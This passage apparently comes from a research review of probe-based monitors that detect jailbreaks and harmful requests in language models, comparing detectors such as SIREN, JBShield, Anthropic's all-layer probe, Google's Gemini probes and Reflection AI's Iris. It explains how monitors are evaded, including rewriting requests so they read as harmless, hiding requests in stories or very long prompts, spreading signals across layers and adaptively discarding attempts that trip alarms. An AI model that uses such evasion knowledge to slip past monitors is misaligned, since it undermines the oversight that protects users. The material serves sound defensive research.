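A monitor that reads several layers could catch an attack that lowers the harm signal in one layer but leaves it intact in another. A monitor that reads several signals could catch an attack that makes a request look harmless but presents it in an unusual way. Separate probes could each learn the mechanism behind one family of attacks. Researchers have built detectors of all these kinds, but most of their tests do not show whether the extra layers, signals or probes help against an unfamiliar kind of attack.

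### More layers can still mean one direction

Suppose a probe joins the activations $h_1,\dots,h_L$ from $L$ layers end to end into one long vector. Its score is

$$s = \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l^{\top}h_l + b.$$

This is still a projection onto one direction, in a space with $L$ times as many coordinates, so the probe misses movement at right angles to that direction. It can detect attacks that a single-layer probe misses, because layers carry different information, but a rise in one layer's contribution to the score can cancel a fall in another's. The same is true of any linear probe that reads all layers, including the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

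Averaging activations over layers is more restrictive because the probe must apply the same weights to every layer. Kirch and colleagues averaged over all layers in their main experiments, and their probes still transferred poorly.

A probe can be linear or nonlinear whether it reads one layer or all of them. If an experiment changes both the number of layers and the type of probe, we can't tell which change helped.

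### Selecting features from every layer

*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a detector that changes both. It runs a prompt or an answer through an unmodified language model and averages the activations over all tokens at each layer. Training then takes two rounds.

In the first round, a linear probe at each layer learns to separate harmful from safe text, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero. SIREN keeps the coordinates with the largest weights, which Jiao and colleagues call safety neurons. It also gives each layer a weight based on its probe's score on validation data, $f_l$:

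$$\alpha_l=\frac{f_l-f_{\min}}{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}.$$

The best layer gets a weight of 1 and the worst gets 0. In the second round, a small neural network takes the weighted neurons from all layers as input and outputs a harmfulness score.

SIREN was trained on 236,528 examples from seven public safety datasets. On the test portions of those datasets, it averaged an F1 of 86.7 when reading Qwen3-4B, compared with 83.4 for Qwen3Guard-4B, a guard model built from the same base model. SIREN's average F1 was also higher in the other three pairs, by 3.9 to 15.0 points.

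Some of this lead probably comes from SIREN having learned how each dataset labels harm, since the guard models ran as released. SIREN also trailed Qwen3Guard-4B on WildGuardMix, scoring 88.3 to its 90.6. That dataset contains many adversarial prompts, as Oldfield, Torr and colleagues note in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025).

The best single-layer probe in Qwen3-4B scored about 79, roughly 8 points below SIREN. That gap combines the effects of reading more layers and using a nonlinear classifier. Testing a linear probe on SIREN's selected neurons and a neural network on the best single layer would separate the two effects. SIREN's layer weights contributed little, since giving all layers equal weight lowered the average F1 by 1.3 points in each of the two models tested.

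Jiao and colleagues tested SIREN on the written reasoning of three models that had received harmful prompts. At the 8-billion-parameter size, SIREN beat the guard model by an average of 11.2 points. This is good evidence that SIREN works on text unlike its training data, but the test did not hold out any family of attack.

### Separating the goal from the framing

PAIR, an attack that rewrites prompts, can make a harmful request score lower than harmless ones on the harmfulness direction in Llama-3.1-8B. FrameShield, the detector in *Hiding in Plain Text*, targets such attacks, which keep a harmful goal but change how the prompt presents it. It reads only one layer, but it splits the activation there into one vector for the goal and another for the framing, then checks the second for unusual framing.

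The training data, GoalFrameBench, contains 6,269 prompts. GPT-4.1 wrote most of them by changing either the goal or the framing of existing prompts, including PAIR jailbreaks, while keeping the other fixed. A small network learns from pairs of these prompts to produce similar goal vectors for prompts with the same goal and similar framing vectors for prompts with the same framing.

FrameShield then compares a new prompt's framing vector with those of about 1,200 harmless prompts. It rescales the vector so that harmless prompts vary equally in every direction, which gives $z$, and removes the part that lies along the main directions of harmless variation. If $P$ contains those directions, the score is the squared length of what remains:

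$$s(x)=\lVert z-PP^{\top}z\rVert^2.$$

The monitor flags prompts above the 95th percentile of the harmless scores.

One version of the detector reads the last layer, and another reads whichever later layer best separates harmful from harmless calibration prompts. On GoalFrameBench, the second version's accuracy ranged from 0.74 to 0.94 across eight models. JBShield, an earlier detector, scored 0.59 to 0.75 and did worse in every model. The last-layer version beat JBShield in seven models, but in Llama-2-7B its accuracy was only 0.58 and its F1 was 0.70. If half of the test prompts were harmful, those figures imply that it flagged about 80% of the harmless ones, although its threshold was meant to flag 5%.

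It is also unclear how well FrameShield separates framing from goal. Many harmless prompts in GoalFrameBench use the same fictional or professional framings as the harmful ones. In one harmless prompt, a film consultant describes how a character protects his work from piracy. A vector that contained only framing would give the same score to harmful and harmless requests in identical scenes. Some information about the goal must therefore remain in the framing vector, and *Hiding in Plain Text* treats a limited amount of this leakage as useful. Across the eight models, framing explained 22–29% of the variation in the framing vector, and the goal explained 18–26%.

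This leakage may also explain the mixed results on unseen goals. In one test, the harmless reference prompts left out some categories of goal, such as fraud or misinformation. On those categories, the selected-layer version's accuracy was 6 or 7 points higher than the original result in three models but lower in the other five, falling from 0.94 to 0.65 in Qwen2.5-7B. This test varies only the harmful goal, not the kind of attack.

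*JBShield* (2025) also uses two signals but raises an alarm only when both are high. Its "toxic" direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and its "jailbreak" direction separates jailbroken prompts from plain harmful ones. Requiring both should prevent false alarms on stories that resemble a jailbreak but contain nothing harmful. However, an attack can evade the monitor by lowering either signal.

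The two signals also need to be reasonably independent. One test replaced the harmful content in 850 prompts from AutoDAN, an attack that often uses roleplay, with harmless content. JBShield flagged 3–9% of the modified prompts in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, but 81% in Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B. In those last two models, the attack's format alone usually activated the direction meant to detect harm.

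### A separate verdict from each layer

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, trained a separate classifier for each layer instead of joining the layers together. For each layer, they stacked the activations from many prompts into a three-dimensional array, with one axis for prompts, one for tokens and one for coordinates. They then approximated the array as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

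$$\mathcal{X}\approx\sum_{r=1}^{20} a_r\circ b_r\circ c_r.$$

Each $a_r$ records how strongly pattern $r$ appears in each prompt, so every prompt has 20 numbers per layer. A classifier uses them to predict whether the prompt is a jailbreak.

For a new prompt, the system multiplies the activation $x$ by a fixed matrix and applies logistic regression:

$$p=\sigma\big(v^{\top}(W^{\top}x)+b\big)=\sigma\big((Wv)^{\top}x+b\big).$$

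The second form shows that each layer's classifier is a single-direction probe along $Wv$. The complete system uses one such probe per layer and does not sum their outputs.

Kadali and Papalexakis used these probabilities to skip layers, bypassing any layer whose jailbreak probability exceeded 0.7. They tested this on a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose safety training had been disabled, using 100 jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts. Skipping layers stopped 78 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 harmless prompts intact. Skipping only the attention modules stopped 61 and preserved 92.

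These figures are not detection rates, because they count incoherent answers as successful defences, and Kadali and Papalexakis do not report how many of the jailbreaks would have failed without the intervention. The test also cannot show how the method handles a new jailbreak route, because the training and test jailbreaks came from the same collection. Most of these jailbreaks used personas, roleplay or instructions to ignore safety rules, and none used optimised suffixes or PAIR.

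The 22 failures show a weakness in judging each layer separately. Kadali and Papalexakis suggest that some attacks spread their influence across many layers without strongly activating any of them. If ten layers each give a probability of 0.6, none crosses the threshold of 0.7. A probe that adds up evidence across layers could flag this prompt, but it would have to account for the strong correlation between neighbouring layers.

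### Three ways to combine readings

An invented example shows how the main ways of combining readings differ. Suppose a monitor takes one number, $a$, from an early layer and another, $b$, from a late layer. Harmless prompts are at $(0,0)$, attack A moves harmful prompts to $(2,-2)$, and attack B moves them to $(-2,2)$.

No linear probe that reads both layers can separate these attacks from the harmless prompts. The harmless prompts are at $(0,0)$, halfway between the attacks, so their score is the average of the attacks' scores. If both attacks reach the threshold, the harmless prompts do too.

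Training one probe per attack family solves this. A probe for attack A can use the score $a-b$, and a probe for attack B can use $b-a$. The monitor takes the higher score, which is 4 for either attack and 0 for a harmless prompt.

A nonlinear classifier can achieve the same result with the score $(a-b)^2$, which is 16 for either attack and 0 for harmless prompts. Oldfield and colleagues developed a general version of this idea for a single layer. Their classifier starts with a linear probe and adds powers of further projections. With squares only, the score for an activation $z$ is

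$$s(z)=w_0+w^{\top}z+\sum_{r}\lambda_r(u_r^{\top}z)^2.$$

The classifier can stop at the linear part to save computation when that part gives a confident answer. In some of the four models tested, the extra terms raised accuracy on particular categories of harmful prompt by up to 10% over a linear probe, so nonlinearity can help even without reading more layers. However, the training and test prompts both came from WildGuardMix, so this result doesn't show how well the classifier handles unseen attack families.

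The main cost of taking the highest score is additional false alarms. If ten probes each flag 1% of harmless inputs and their errors are independent, the share that at least one of them flags is

$$1-0.99^{10}\approx 9.6\%.$$

To keep the total false-positive rate at 1%, each probe could flag only about 0.1% of harmless prompts. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, this raises each probe's threshold from 2.33 to 3.09 standard deviations above the harmless mean. If a jailbreak family's scores on its own probe have the same spread and average 3 standard deviations above that mean, the probe's detection rate for that family would fall from 75% to 46%.

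Probes that read the same model often make the same mistakes, so ten probes with a 1% false positive rate each would have a combined rate somewhere between 1% and 10%. Developers can hold the combined rate to about 1% by taking the highest probe score for each harmless calibration prompt and setting one threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. That threshold generally rises as they add probes, which makes each probe less sensitive.

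JBShield averaged 0.95 accuracy across nine attacks and five models, but it was calibrated separately for each attack, using 30 jailbroken prompts of that type, 30 plain harmful prompts and 30 harmless ones. The operators of a deployed monitor don't know in advance which attack someone will use. If they ran all nine versions and raised an alarm whenever one fired, they would flag more harmless prompts than any single version does.

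One probe trained on all six types of prompt injection in *BASIS* can replace six separate probes because the types are so closely related. This may not hold for jailbreaks that move activations in opposing directions.

With separate probes, developers can add one for a new attack without changing the scores of the others, whereas retraining a shared probe can make it worse at detecting older attacks. They still have to raise the thresholds after adding a probe to keep the same false positive rate.

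### When an attack belongs to no trained family

Suppose a new attack, C, moves harmful prompts to $(2,2)$ in the example. The probes for attacks A and B and the nonlinear classifier all give these prompts a score of 0, treating them as ordinary harmless prompts. Per-family probes catch a new attack only if it resembles a known one along a direction they read. The same is true of more flexible classifiers, and Kirch and colleagues' nonlinear probes handled unseen attacks no better than their linear ones.

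JBShield was tested on this problem in Mistral-7B by calibrating it on one attack and applying it to another. Accuracy was above 0.84 in most cases. For AutoDAN and two attacks that translate or encode the request, it was above 0.90 whichever attack provided the calibration data. Puzzler, which disguises the request linguistically, was an exception, with an accuracy of about 0.75 and an F1 below 0.2. F1 could not be that low at that accuracy if half the test prompts were attacks, so the test must have contained relatively few Puzzler prompts, and false alarms could easily outnumber correct detections. The good results on the other attacks suggest that attacks share a signal JBShield can use, but they do not include detection rates at a low false positive rate.

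Another approach is to flag anything that differs from harmless traffic. In the example, attack C is as far from $(0,0)$ as attacks A and B, so a monitor that measures this distance would catch all three. It would also flag an unusual harmless prompt at $(2,2)$.

MTK, from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), compares a new prompt with stored harmful and harmless examples at each layer. It sorts the examples by their distance from the prompt and averages the ranks of the nearest few harmless ones. If the nearest three harmless examples rank first, third and fifth, the average is 3. The averages from successive layers form a trajectory, and an anomaly detector trained only on trajectories from harmless prompts measures how unusual it is.

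MTK can therefore respond to a request that an attack has made look too harmless, as well as to one that looks harmful. Tehabsim and colleagues found that in three of four models, SAA prompts had fewer harmful examples near the top of the ranking than ordinary harmless prompts did. MTK still ranked SAA prompts as more anomalous than most harmless ones, but few SAA prompts crossed the threshold.

Tehabsim and colleagues' comparison is the most direct test of whether reading more layers helps against unseen families. MTK's stored examples were also the training data for their single-layer linear probe, so neither detector had seen the twelve attack families. The table shows the average share of attacks that each detector caught at two target false positive rates:

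| Model | Linear probe, 1% | MTK, 1% | Linear probe, 5% | MTK, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 36.3% | 12.5% | 70.5% | 57.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.6% | 17.4% | 68.3% | 74.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.6% | 16.0% | 50.6% | 60.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 18.8% | 36.9% | 40.3% | 55.4% |

At the 5% false positive target, MTK did better than the single-layer probe in three of the four models. At 1%, MTK did better only in Vicuna, where its actual false positive rate was 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for the probe. HiddenDetect, which reads a range of middle and late layers, caught between 0.8% and 26.8% of attacks at the 1% target. These detectors differ in more than the number of layers they read, but the results show that reading several layers does not reliably outperform a single direction on unfamiliar attacks.

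MTK's results also depend heavily on its stored examples. In Mistral, changing only those examples made its SAA detection rate vary from 0% to 100%. Developers would need to test several sets of examples before relying on such a detector.

Probes that detect different things at different layers can still fail under the same attack. In tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed, the adaptive attack that evaded their middle-layer probe also evaded their early-layer probe, which mostly detects topic. The attack lowered the middle-layer probe's average score by 66.4 points and the early-layer probe's by 24.6. The early-layer probe was a weak backup even without the attack, because it caught few plain harmful prompts.

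## Probes built for production traffic

A monitor for a widely used AI service has to check every conversation, including very long ones, and interrupt almost none of the harmless ones. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI published probe designs for these conditions. These probes differ from a basic single-direction probe in which layers they read, how they combine tokens and how their developers label the training data.

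### Early tests of cheap monitors

Anthropic had built guard models to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a guard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested whether probes could do the same work at lower cost. They trained linear probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get help with biological weapons, and compared the probes with guard models of several sizes.

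The probes differed mainly in how they combined tokens. The simplest one averaged the activations over the whole prompt. A second kept a running average of the token scores $s_t$,

$$e_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,e_{t-1},$$

and used its highest value as the score for the prompt. A third added a question about biological harm after the prompt and read the activation at the final token.

Cunningham and colleagues compared detection at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The running-average probe performed between two guard models that used 2% and 9% as much compute as the monitored model. The probe that averaged the activations did worse than the smallest guard model, which used 0.6%. Both probes were trained the same way, so the gap between them came entirely from how they combined tokens during monitoring.

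The training data covered several attack families, including jailbreak templates, translations, ciphers and prefilled openings to the model's answer. Some of the test prompts used transformations absent from the training data, but the published results combine them with familiar ones. Another 2,500 test prompts came from red-teamers, people who attack a system to test its safeguards. The red-teamers had attacked other monitors on other Claude models, so nobody had yet tried to evade the probes.

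In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues also tested a probe that averages the scores in every window of consecutive tokens and uses the highest average, an idea that Google later adapted. Their training data contrasted high-stakes conversations with low-stakes ones and was not organised by attack family, so their results provide little evidence about new jailbreaks.

### Reading every layer as the answer appears

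*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes a linear probe that uses the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. For each token $t$, the probe joins these activations into one vector $\psi_t$ and computes $w^{\top}\psi_t+b$. It scores the prompt and then the answer.

Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score an exchange before it ends. Suppose two exchanges open with the same chemistry question and only one goes on to describe a weapon. A standard loss would push the scores for the shared opening towards the middle of the range, because the same tokens are labelled harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other.

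Anthropic's researchers changed the training in two ways. First, they smoothed the scores by replacing each one with the average of the latest 16:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\left(w^{\top}\psi_{t-k}+b\right).$$

At inference, the probe uses a running average instead, because that requires storing only one number between tokens. The probe reads a single direction with either method.

Second, they weighted the loss towards the tokens with the highest scores. If $\ell(y,\bar z_t)$ is the logistic loss for a token in an exchange with label $y$, the total is

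$$L=\sum_t \omega_t\,\ell(y,\bar z_t),\qquad \omega_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}}}.$$

For example, a harmful exchange might have just two scores, −4 for its innocent opening and 2 for its harmful ending. The weights are then about 0.002 and 0.998, and the loss is 0.14. With equal weights the loss would be 2.07, almost all of it from the opening. The weighting therefore lets the probe score the opening as harmless. If the whole exchange were harmless, the same two scores would give a loss of 2.12 with the weighting and 1.07 with equal weights. The weighting also penalizes confident false alarms more heavily in training, which is useful because a single alarm can block the rest of an answer.

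The test used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. An attack counted as stopped if the probe flagged the answer at any point. The probe nearly matched a guard model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and outperformed a guard model about a third that size. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the guard models did, so the 0.1% flag rate on general traffic may not hold for scientists' requests.

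Attack success was lowest with both smoothing and weighting, higher with only one, and highest with neither. The probe also did consistently worse when it read fewer layers. This is cleaner evidence for reading many layers than SIREN's results are, because the probe stayed linear while the number of layers changed. But all the test exchanges concerned weapons of mass destruction, and the comparison does not show whether extra layers help more with unfamiliar attacks than with familiar ones.

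The training data included many kinds of jailbreak, and the test used attacks from red-teamers whose work was held out of training. Different red-teamers often find the same techniques, so this is a weaker test than holding out a whole family of attacks. Anthropic also ran about 1,700 hours of live red-teaming, but only on a cascade that included a probe, so the results do not measure how robust the probe is on its own.

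### The arithmetic of a cheap probe

A linear probe multiplies each number it reads by a weight and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per number. For a model with $L$ layers and $d$ numbers per activation, an all-layer probe therefore needs $2Ld$ operations per token. With the values that *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses for the open model Gemma 3 27B,

$$2Ld = 2\times 46\times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000.$$

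A guard model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations per token, or 8 billion for a model with 4 billion parameters. The probe needs roughly 21,000 times fewer.

This calculation leaves out training and moving data. Developers who train a probe on one layer can save the activations to disk once and reuse them for every design they try. Saving activations from every layer multiplies the storage by the number of layers, so Anthropic's researchers recommend recomputing them during training.

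### Why short-prompt probes fail on long prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (2026) trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes read only the user's input, not the model's answer. The findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini.

The training set had about 3,200 examples, none of them long. The long test prompts were close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. Each contained a request placed before, after or inside a large body of code. Users send similar inputs when they ask a model to work on a whole software project.

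A linear probe that averages over tokens can miss harmful requests in long prompts. Suppose a harmful request takes up 50 tokens that score 4 each, and every other token scores −1. In a 100-token prompt, the average is 1.5. In a 900,000-token prompt, it is −0.9997, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no harmful request.

An attention probe should do better because it learns which tokens to emphasise. Kramár and colleagues first pass each activation through a small neural network to get a vector $y_j$ for token $j$. Each attention head $h$ then has a query vector $q_h$, which determines a token's weight, and a value vector $v_h$, which determines its score:

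$$f_{\text{attention}}=\sum_h\frac{\sum_j e^{q_h^{\top}y_j}\,v_h^{\top}y_j}{\sum_j e^{q_h^{\top}y_j}}.$$

The weights still have to add up to 1, so a very long prompt can dilute the signal here too. If each of the 50 harmful tokens gets $e^8$ (about 3,000) times the weight of an ordinary token, together they receive 99% of the weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 14% in a 900,000-token prompt.

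A design called MultiMax avoids dilution by keeping only the highest-scoring token for each head:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}}=\sum_h\max_j v_h^{\top}y_j.$$

Adding harmless text cannot lower this score but can raise it, because each extra token may produce a stray high value. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, a harmless 900,000-token prompt would have a 59% chance of containing at least one such value.

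The design that Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments is a compromise. It takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then uses the highest average. For one head, the score is

$$f_{\text{rolling}}=\max_t\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}e^{q^{\top}y_j}\,v^{\top}y_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}e^{q^{\top}y_j}}.$$

Text outside the window cannot dilute the score of a harmful passage, and a single token can trigger the probe only if it outweighs the tokens around it. The probe combines ten such heads. None of the three attention-based designs is a single-direction probe, because each has a neural network followed by several value vectors.

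### Results by type of input

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold using separate data, with a heavy penalty for flagging ordinary prompts. The table shows the error rates on the test data. "Running average" is the linear design that Cunningham and colleagues tested, and the last column shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the input.

| Test prompts | Linear, average | Linear, running average | Attention | Rolling attention | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
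|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8.2% | 75.4% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 11.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 1.7% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 5.4% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
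| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Narrative rewrites missed | 47.6% | 14.2% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The plain average and the attention probe missed most of the long attacks, as expected from the arithmetic. The attention probe missed 88% of the attacks and flagged no harmless long inputs, which contradicts Kramár and colleagues' description of it as flagging too many long inputs. The running average caught nearly all the long attacks but flagged about three-quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The rolling attention probe avoided both failures.

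The results here may understate how well linear probes can perform. In a separate comparison on 12 public datasets, Google's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.94 on the same data. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for larger probes. If the same settings also weakened the linear probes for cyberattacks, part of the newer designs' advantage comes from better training.

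The last two rows of the table show results on attacks the probes had not seen, because the training data contained no jailbreaks. The researchers made the known jailbreaks by applying published techniques, such as adding an optimised suffix, to harmful prompts. They made the narrative rewrites by having another model hide each request inside a story. The rolling attention probe missed 2.4% of the known jailbreaks and 42.5% of the narrative rewrites.

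This difference is consistent with Chua and colleagues' measurements in Llama-3.1-8B, where rewriting a request made it look harmless on the harmfulness direction. Many known jailbreaks leave the original request readable, so a probe that picks out the most suspicious short passage can still detect it. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash also missed more of the rewrites than of the known jailbreaks, so part of the difficulty may come from the text itself. The result for known jailbreaks is also an average over many techniques, so one of them could still get through most of the time.

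The detection rates depend heavily on the threshold. When Kramár and colleagues chose a threshold that gave missed attacks a fifth of their original weight, the rolling attention probe flagged 0.2% of ordinary prompts instead of 0.7%. But it then missed 7.7% of the known jailbreaks and 69.6% of the narrative rewrites.

### What more varied training data adds

Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and diverse training data to work on many kinds of input. Their clearest test of the need for diverse data was adding long prompts to the attention probe's training set. The probe then missed 1.3% of long attacks, down from 87.9%, and 35.5% of narrative rewrites, down from 43.4%. It flagged 0.6% of ordinary prompts, up from 0.3%.

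Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, largely because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The rolling attention probe did about as well on long attacks after training only on short examples. Better pooling can therefore replace some training data when the problem is prompt length. It did not do so for narrative rewrites, which change how the request is written as well as the text around it.

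Reflection AI has better evidence on the effect of varied training data. Alfano and colleagues trained one version of their cyber-misuse probe only on sessions from their own automated red-teaming system, and another on a mixture that also included real user traffic and data from outside vendors. The mixture had slightly fewer labelled passages in total. They measured detection with a partial AUROC, which covers only false positive rates up to 10% and is rescaled so that chance performance scores 0.5.

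On new sessions from the red-teaming system, the two versions scored 0.937 and 0.930. On user traffic and vendor data, the first version scored only 0.698, and the mixture raised this to 0.836. More synthetic data of a similar kind would probably not have closed that gap. These results agree with Fomin's finding that probes lose accuracy on datasets they were not trained on.

### A probe with a memory

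The full version of this probe, Iris Cyber Probe, was published in November 2026. It monitors Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model, which can work as an agent in sessions of more than 200,000 tokens. In such sessions, a command to erase a database might be routine maintenance or sabotage, depending on messages that came much earlier.

The activation for each token already reflects the earlier text, but Iris also keeps a record of its own. It reads one layer, compresses each activation from 5,120 numbers to 64 and uses the result to update a memory vector $m_t$ of 128 numbers. The update follows a design called minGRU:

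$$m_t=(1-g_t)\odot m_{t-1}+g_t\odot\tilde m_t.$$

Here $\tilde m_t$ is the new content from the current token, and $g_t$ contains values between 0 and 1 that determine how much of each coordinate to replace. The symbol $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication. A final linear layer converts the memory into a harm score.

The running average in earlier probes is also a kind of memory, but it fades at a fixed rate. With a weight of 0.5, a token's influence falls below 0.1% after ten more tokens. Iris learns when to update, so it can keep a warning sign for thousands of tokens if $g_t$ stays near zero in the relevant coordinates.

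Alfano and colleagues also changed how they labelled the training conversations. A language model divided each conversation into passages, each covering one request, action or explanation, and a second step labelled each passage as harmful or harmless. A refusal could therefore be labelled harmless even when it followed a harmful request. The 52,387 conversations yielded about a million labelled passages.

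To measure the effect of passage labels, they trained matched probes with one label per conversation. In one of the three comparisons, the partial AUROC for identifying harmful requests was 0.900 with passage labels and 0.641 with conversation labels. For identifying conversations that contained any harm, it was 0.947 with passage labels and 0.958 with conversation labels. Passage labels thus make a probe much better at locating harm within a conversation, but not at detecting whether the conversation contains any.

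### Comparing Iris with other monitors

Alfano and colleagues did not test a linear probe. Their closest baseline is a small neural network (MLP) that scores each token from its current activation and has no memory. They also tested a simpler attention probe and several language models that read the text, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They set each monitor's threshold to flag at most about 5% of harmless conversations in the calibration data.

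| Monitor | Harmful passages detected | Harmless passages flagged | Harmful conversations detected | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| MLP without memory | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 5.3% |
| Attention probe | 88.4% | 16.7% | 93.0% | 6.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |

Iris detected 20 percentage points more of the harmful passages than Kimi K3, but it also flagged more of the harmless ones. It still did better when the researchers compared the monitors over a range of thresholds, with a partial AUROC of 0.884 compared with 0.781 for Kimi K3. The MLP scored 0.835, so about half of Iris's lead over Kimi K3 did not depend on the memory.

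For whole conversations, the gap almost disappeared. Kimi K3 flagged 92.6% of the harmful ones and Iris flagged 94.1%. If an alarm ends the conversation or sends it to a reviewer, Iris therefore detects few more harmful conversations at this threshold. Its advantage matters more when the system responds to particular passages, for example by steering the model towards a safe answer. At a stricter threshold, meant to flag 1% of harmless conversations, the gap was wider. Iris flagged 80.2% of harmful conversations and Kimi K3 flagged 64.9%.

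The comparison also favours Iris because the same labelling system produced its training data and the test labels, so Iris could learn how that system interprets the rules. Kimi K3 received the rules in a prompt and judged each passage once, while the labelling system used many calls to a language model. Iris may therefore be better than Kimi K3 at predicting the labels without being better at judging difficult cases. However, the researchers found that many of the passages labelled harmless that Iris flagged in harmful conversations did look harmful, so some of its apparent mistakes were probably errors in the labels.

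The training data covered several attack families. The red-teaming system used an adaptive agent, PAIR, five persuasion strategies and repeated sampling. The researchers trained one version on direct requests and tested it on adversarial ones. Its partial AUROC was 0.910, compared with 0.917 for a version trained on adversarial requests. The researchers did not test how well training transfers to an unseen attack family by leaving out one family at a time.

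This is a good result for transfer from plain requests to attacks, but the direct and adversarial sessions came from the same system. The result is also an average over all of that system's techniques, so performance could still have dropped sharply on one family of them. The drop was much larger on user and vendor data, which suggests that transfer within one synthetic collection is easier than transfer to a new source.

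Iris needs about 688,000 operations per token, less than twice as many as Anthropic's linear probe. It still slows the service because the system waits for a score before releasing each token. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe on one of Beam's four GPUs, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth GPU cut the loss in output to 0.6%, but output per GPU was about 20% lower because the same work then occupied five GPUs instead of four.

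### Replayed attacks and adaptive attackers

Alfano and colleagues tested Iris on jailbreaks recorded from Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. Of Shade's 15,507 attempts against Beam, 1,282 (8.27%) had succeeded. The researchers ran these successful attempts through Beam again with the probe switched on. Iris flagged 1,171 before the answer began and 24 more during the answer. It did not flag the remaining 87, which were 0.56% of all attempts.

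Iris caught 93% of attacks that had already got past the model's own safeguards. This is more informative than detecting failed attacks, since Luo and colleagues found that a harmfulness score can catch many failed attacks while missing most successful ones. It is less clear how new these attacks were to the probe, because Gray Swan also supplied some of its training conversations, which may use some of the same techniques.

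A more basic limitation of the replay is that Shade adapted its attacks to Beam without any information about Iris. It therefore could not learn to avoid wording that raised the probe's score, and it stopped developing an attack once Beam complied. With the probe in place, an attacker could discard the versions that raised an alarm and keep improving the rest. The 0.56% is the share of existing attacks that evade the probe, and it does not measure how hard it is to find one that does.

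Repeated attempts help an attacker even without such feedback. If every attempt had an independent 0.56% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and some goals are harder than others. In the replay, Shade had succeeded at least once on 77 of 88 harmful goals, and monitoring missed at least one success on 16 of those.

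An adaptive test can give a very different result from a fixed one, as it did for Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe. Iris might resist adaptive attacks better because it is much more complex than that probe, but testing this requires an attacker who gets feedback from Iris. Kramár and colleagues say their new probe designs do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### When developers update the model

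A probe reads a particular model's activations, and developers often replace the model. Tsatsos found earlier that after a model was fine-tuned, probes could keep their ranking of prompts but raise more false alarms. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this problem for 16 public updates to models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe on the old model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied both unchanged to the new model.

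In the first part of the study, most updates turned a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. In the second part, most updates were to models that were already chat models, and the rate at least doubled in two of nine comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The second part is closer to how a deployed assistant is updated. But the two parts also used different prompt formats, which may explain some of the difference.

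Turning Mistral-7B v0.1 into a chat model raised the false positive rate the most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.006. Detection of harmful prompts rose from 39.6% to 79.1%, so a developer who looked only at detection would have thought the monitor had improved.

The opposite happened when Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to version 0.2. Detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, and the false positive rate fell by about 95%. The AUROC again barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. A developer who did not test the monitor on harmful prompts could easily mistake the drop in alarms for an improvement.

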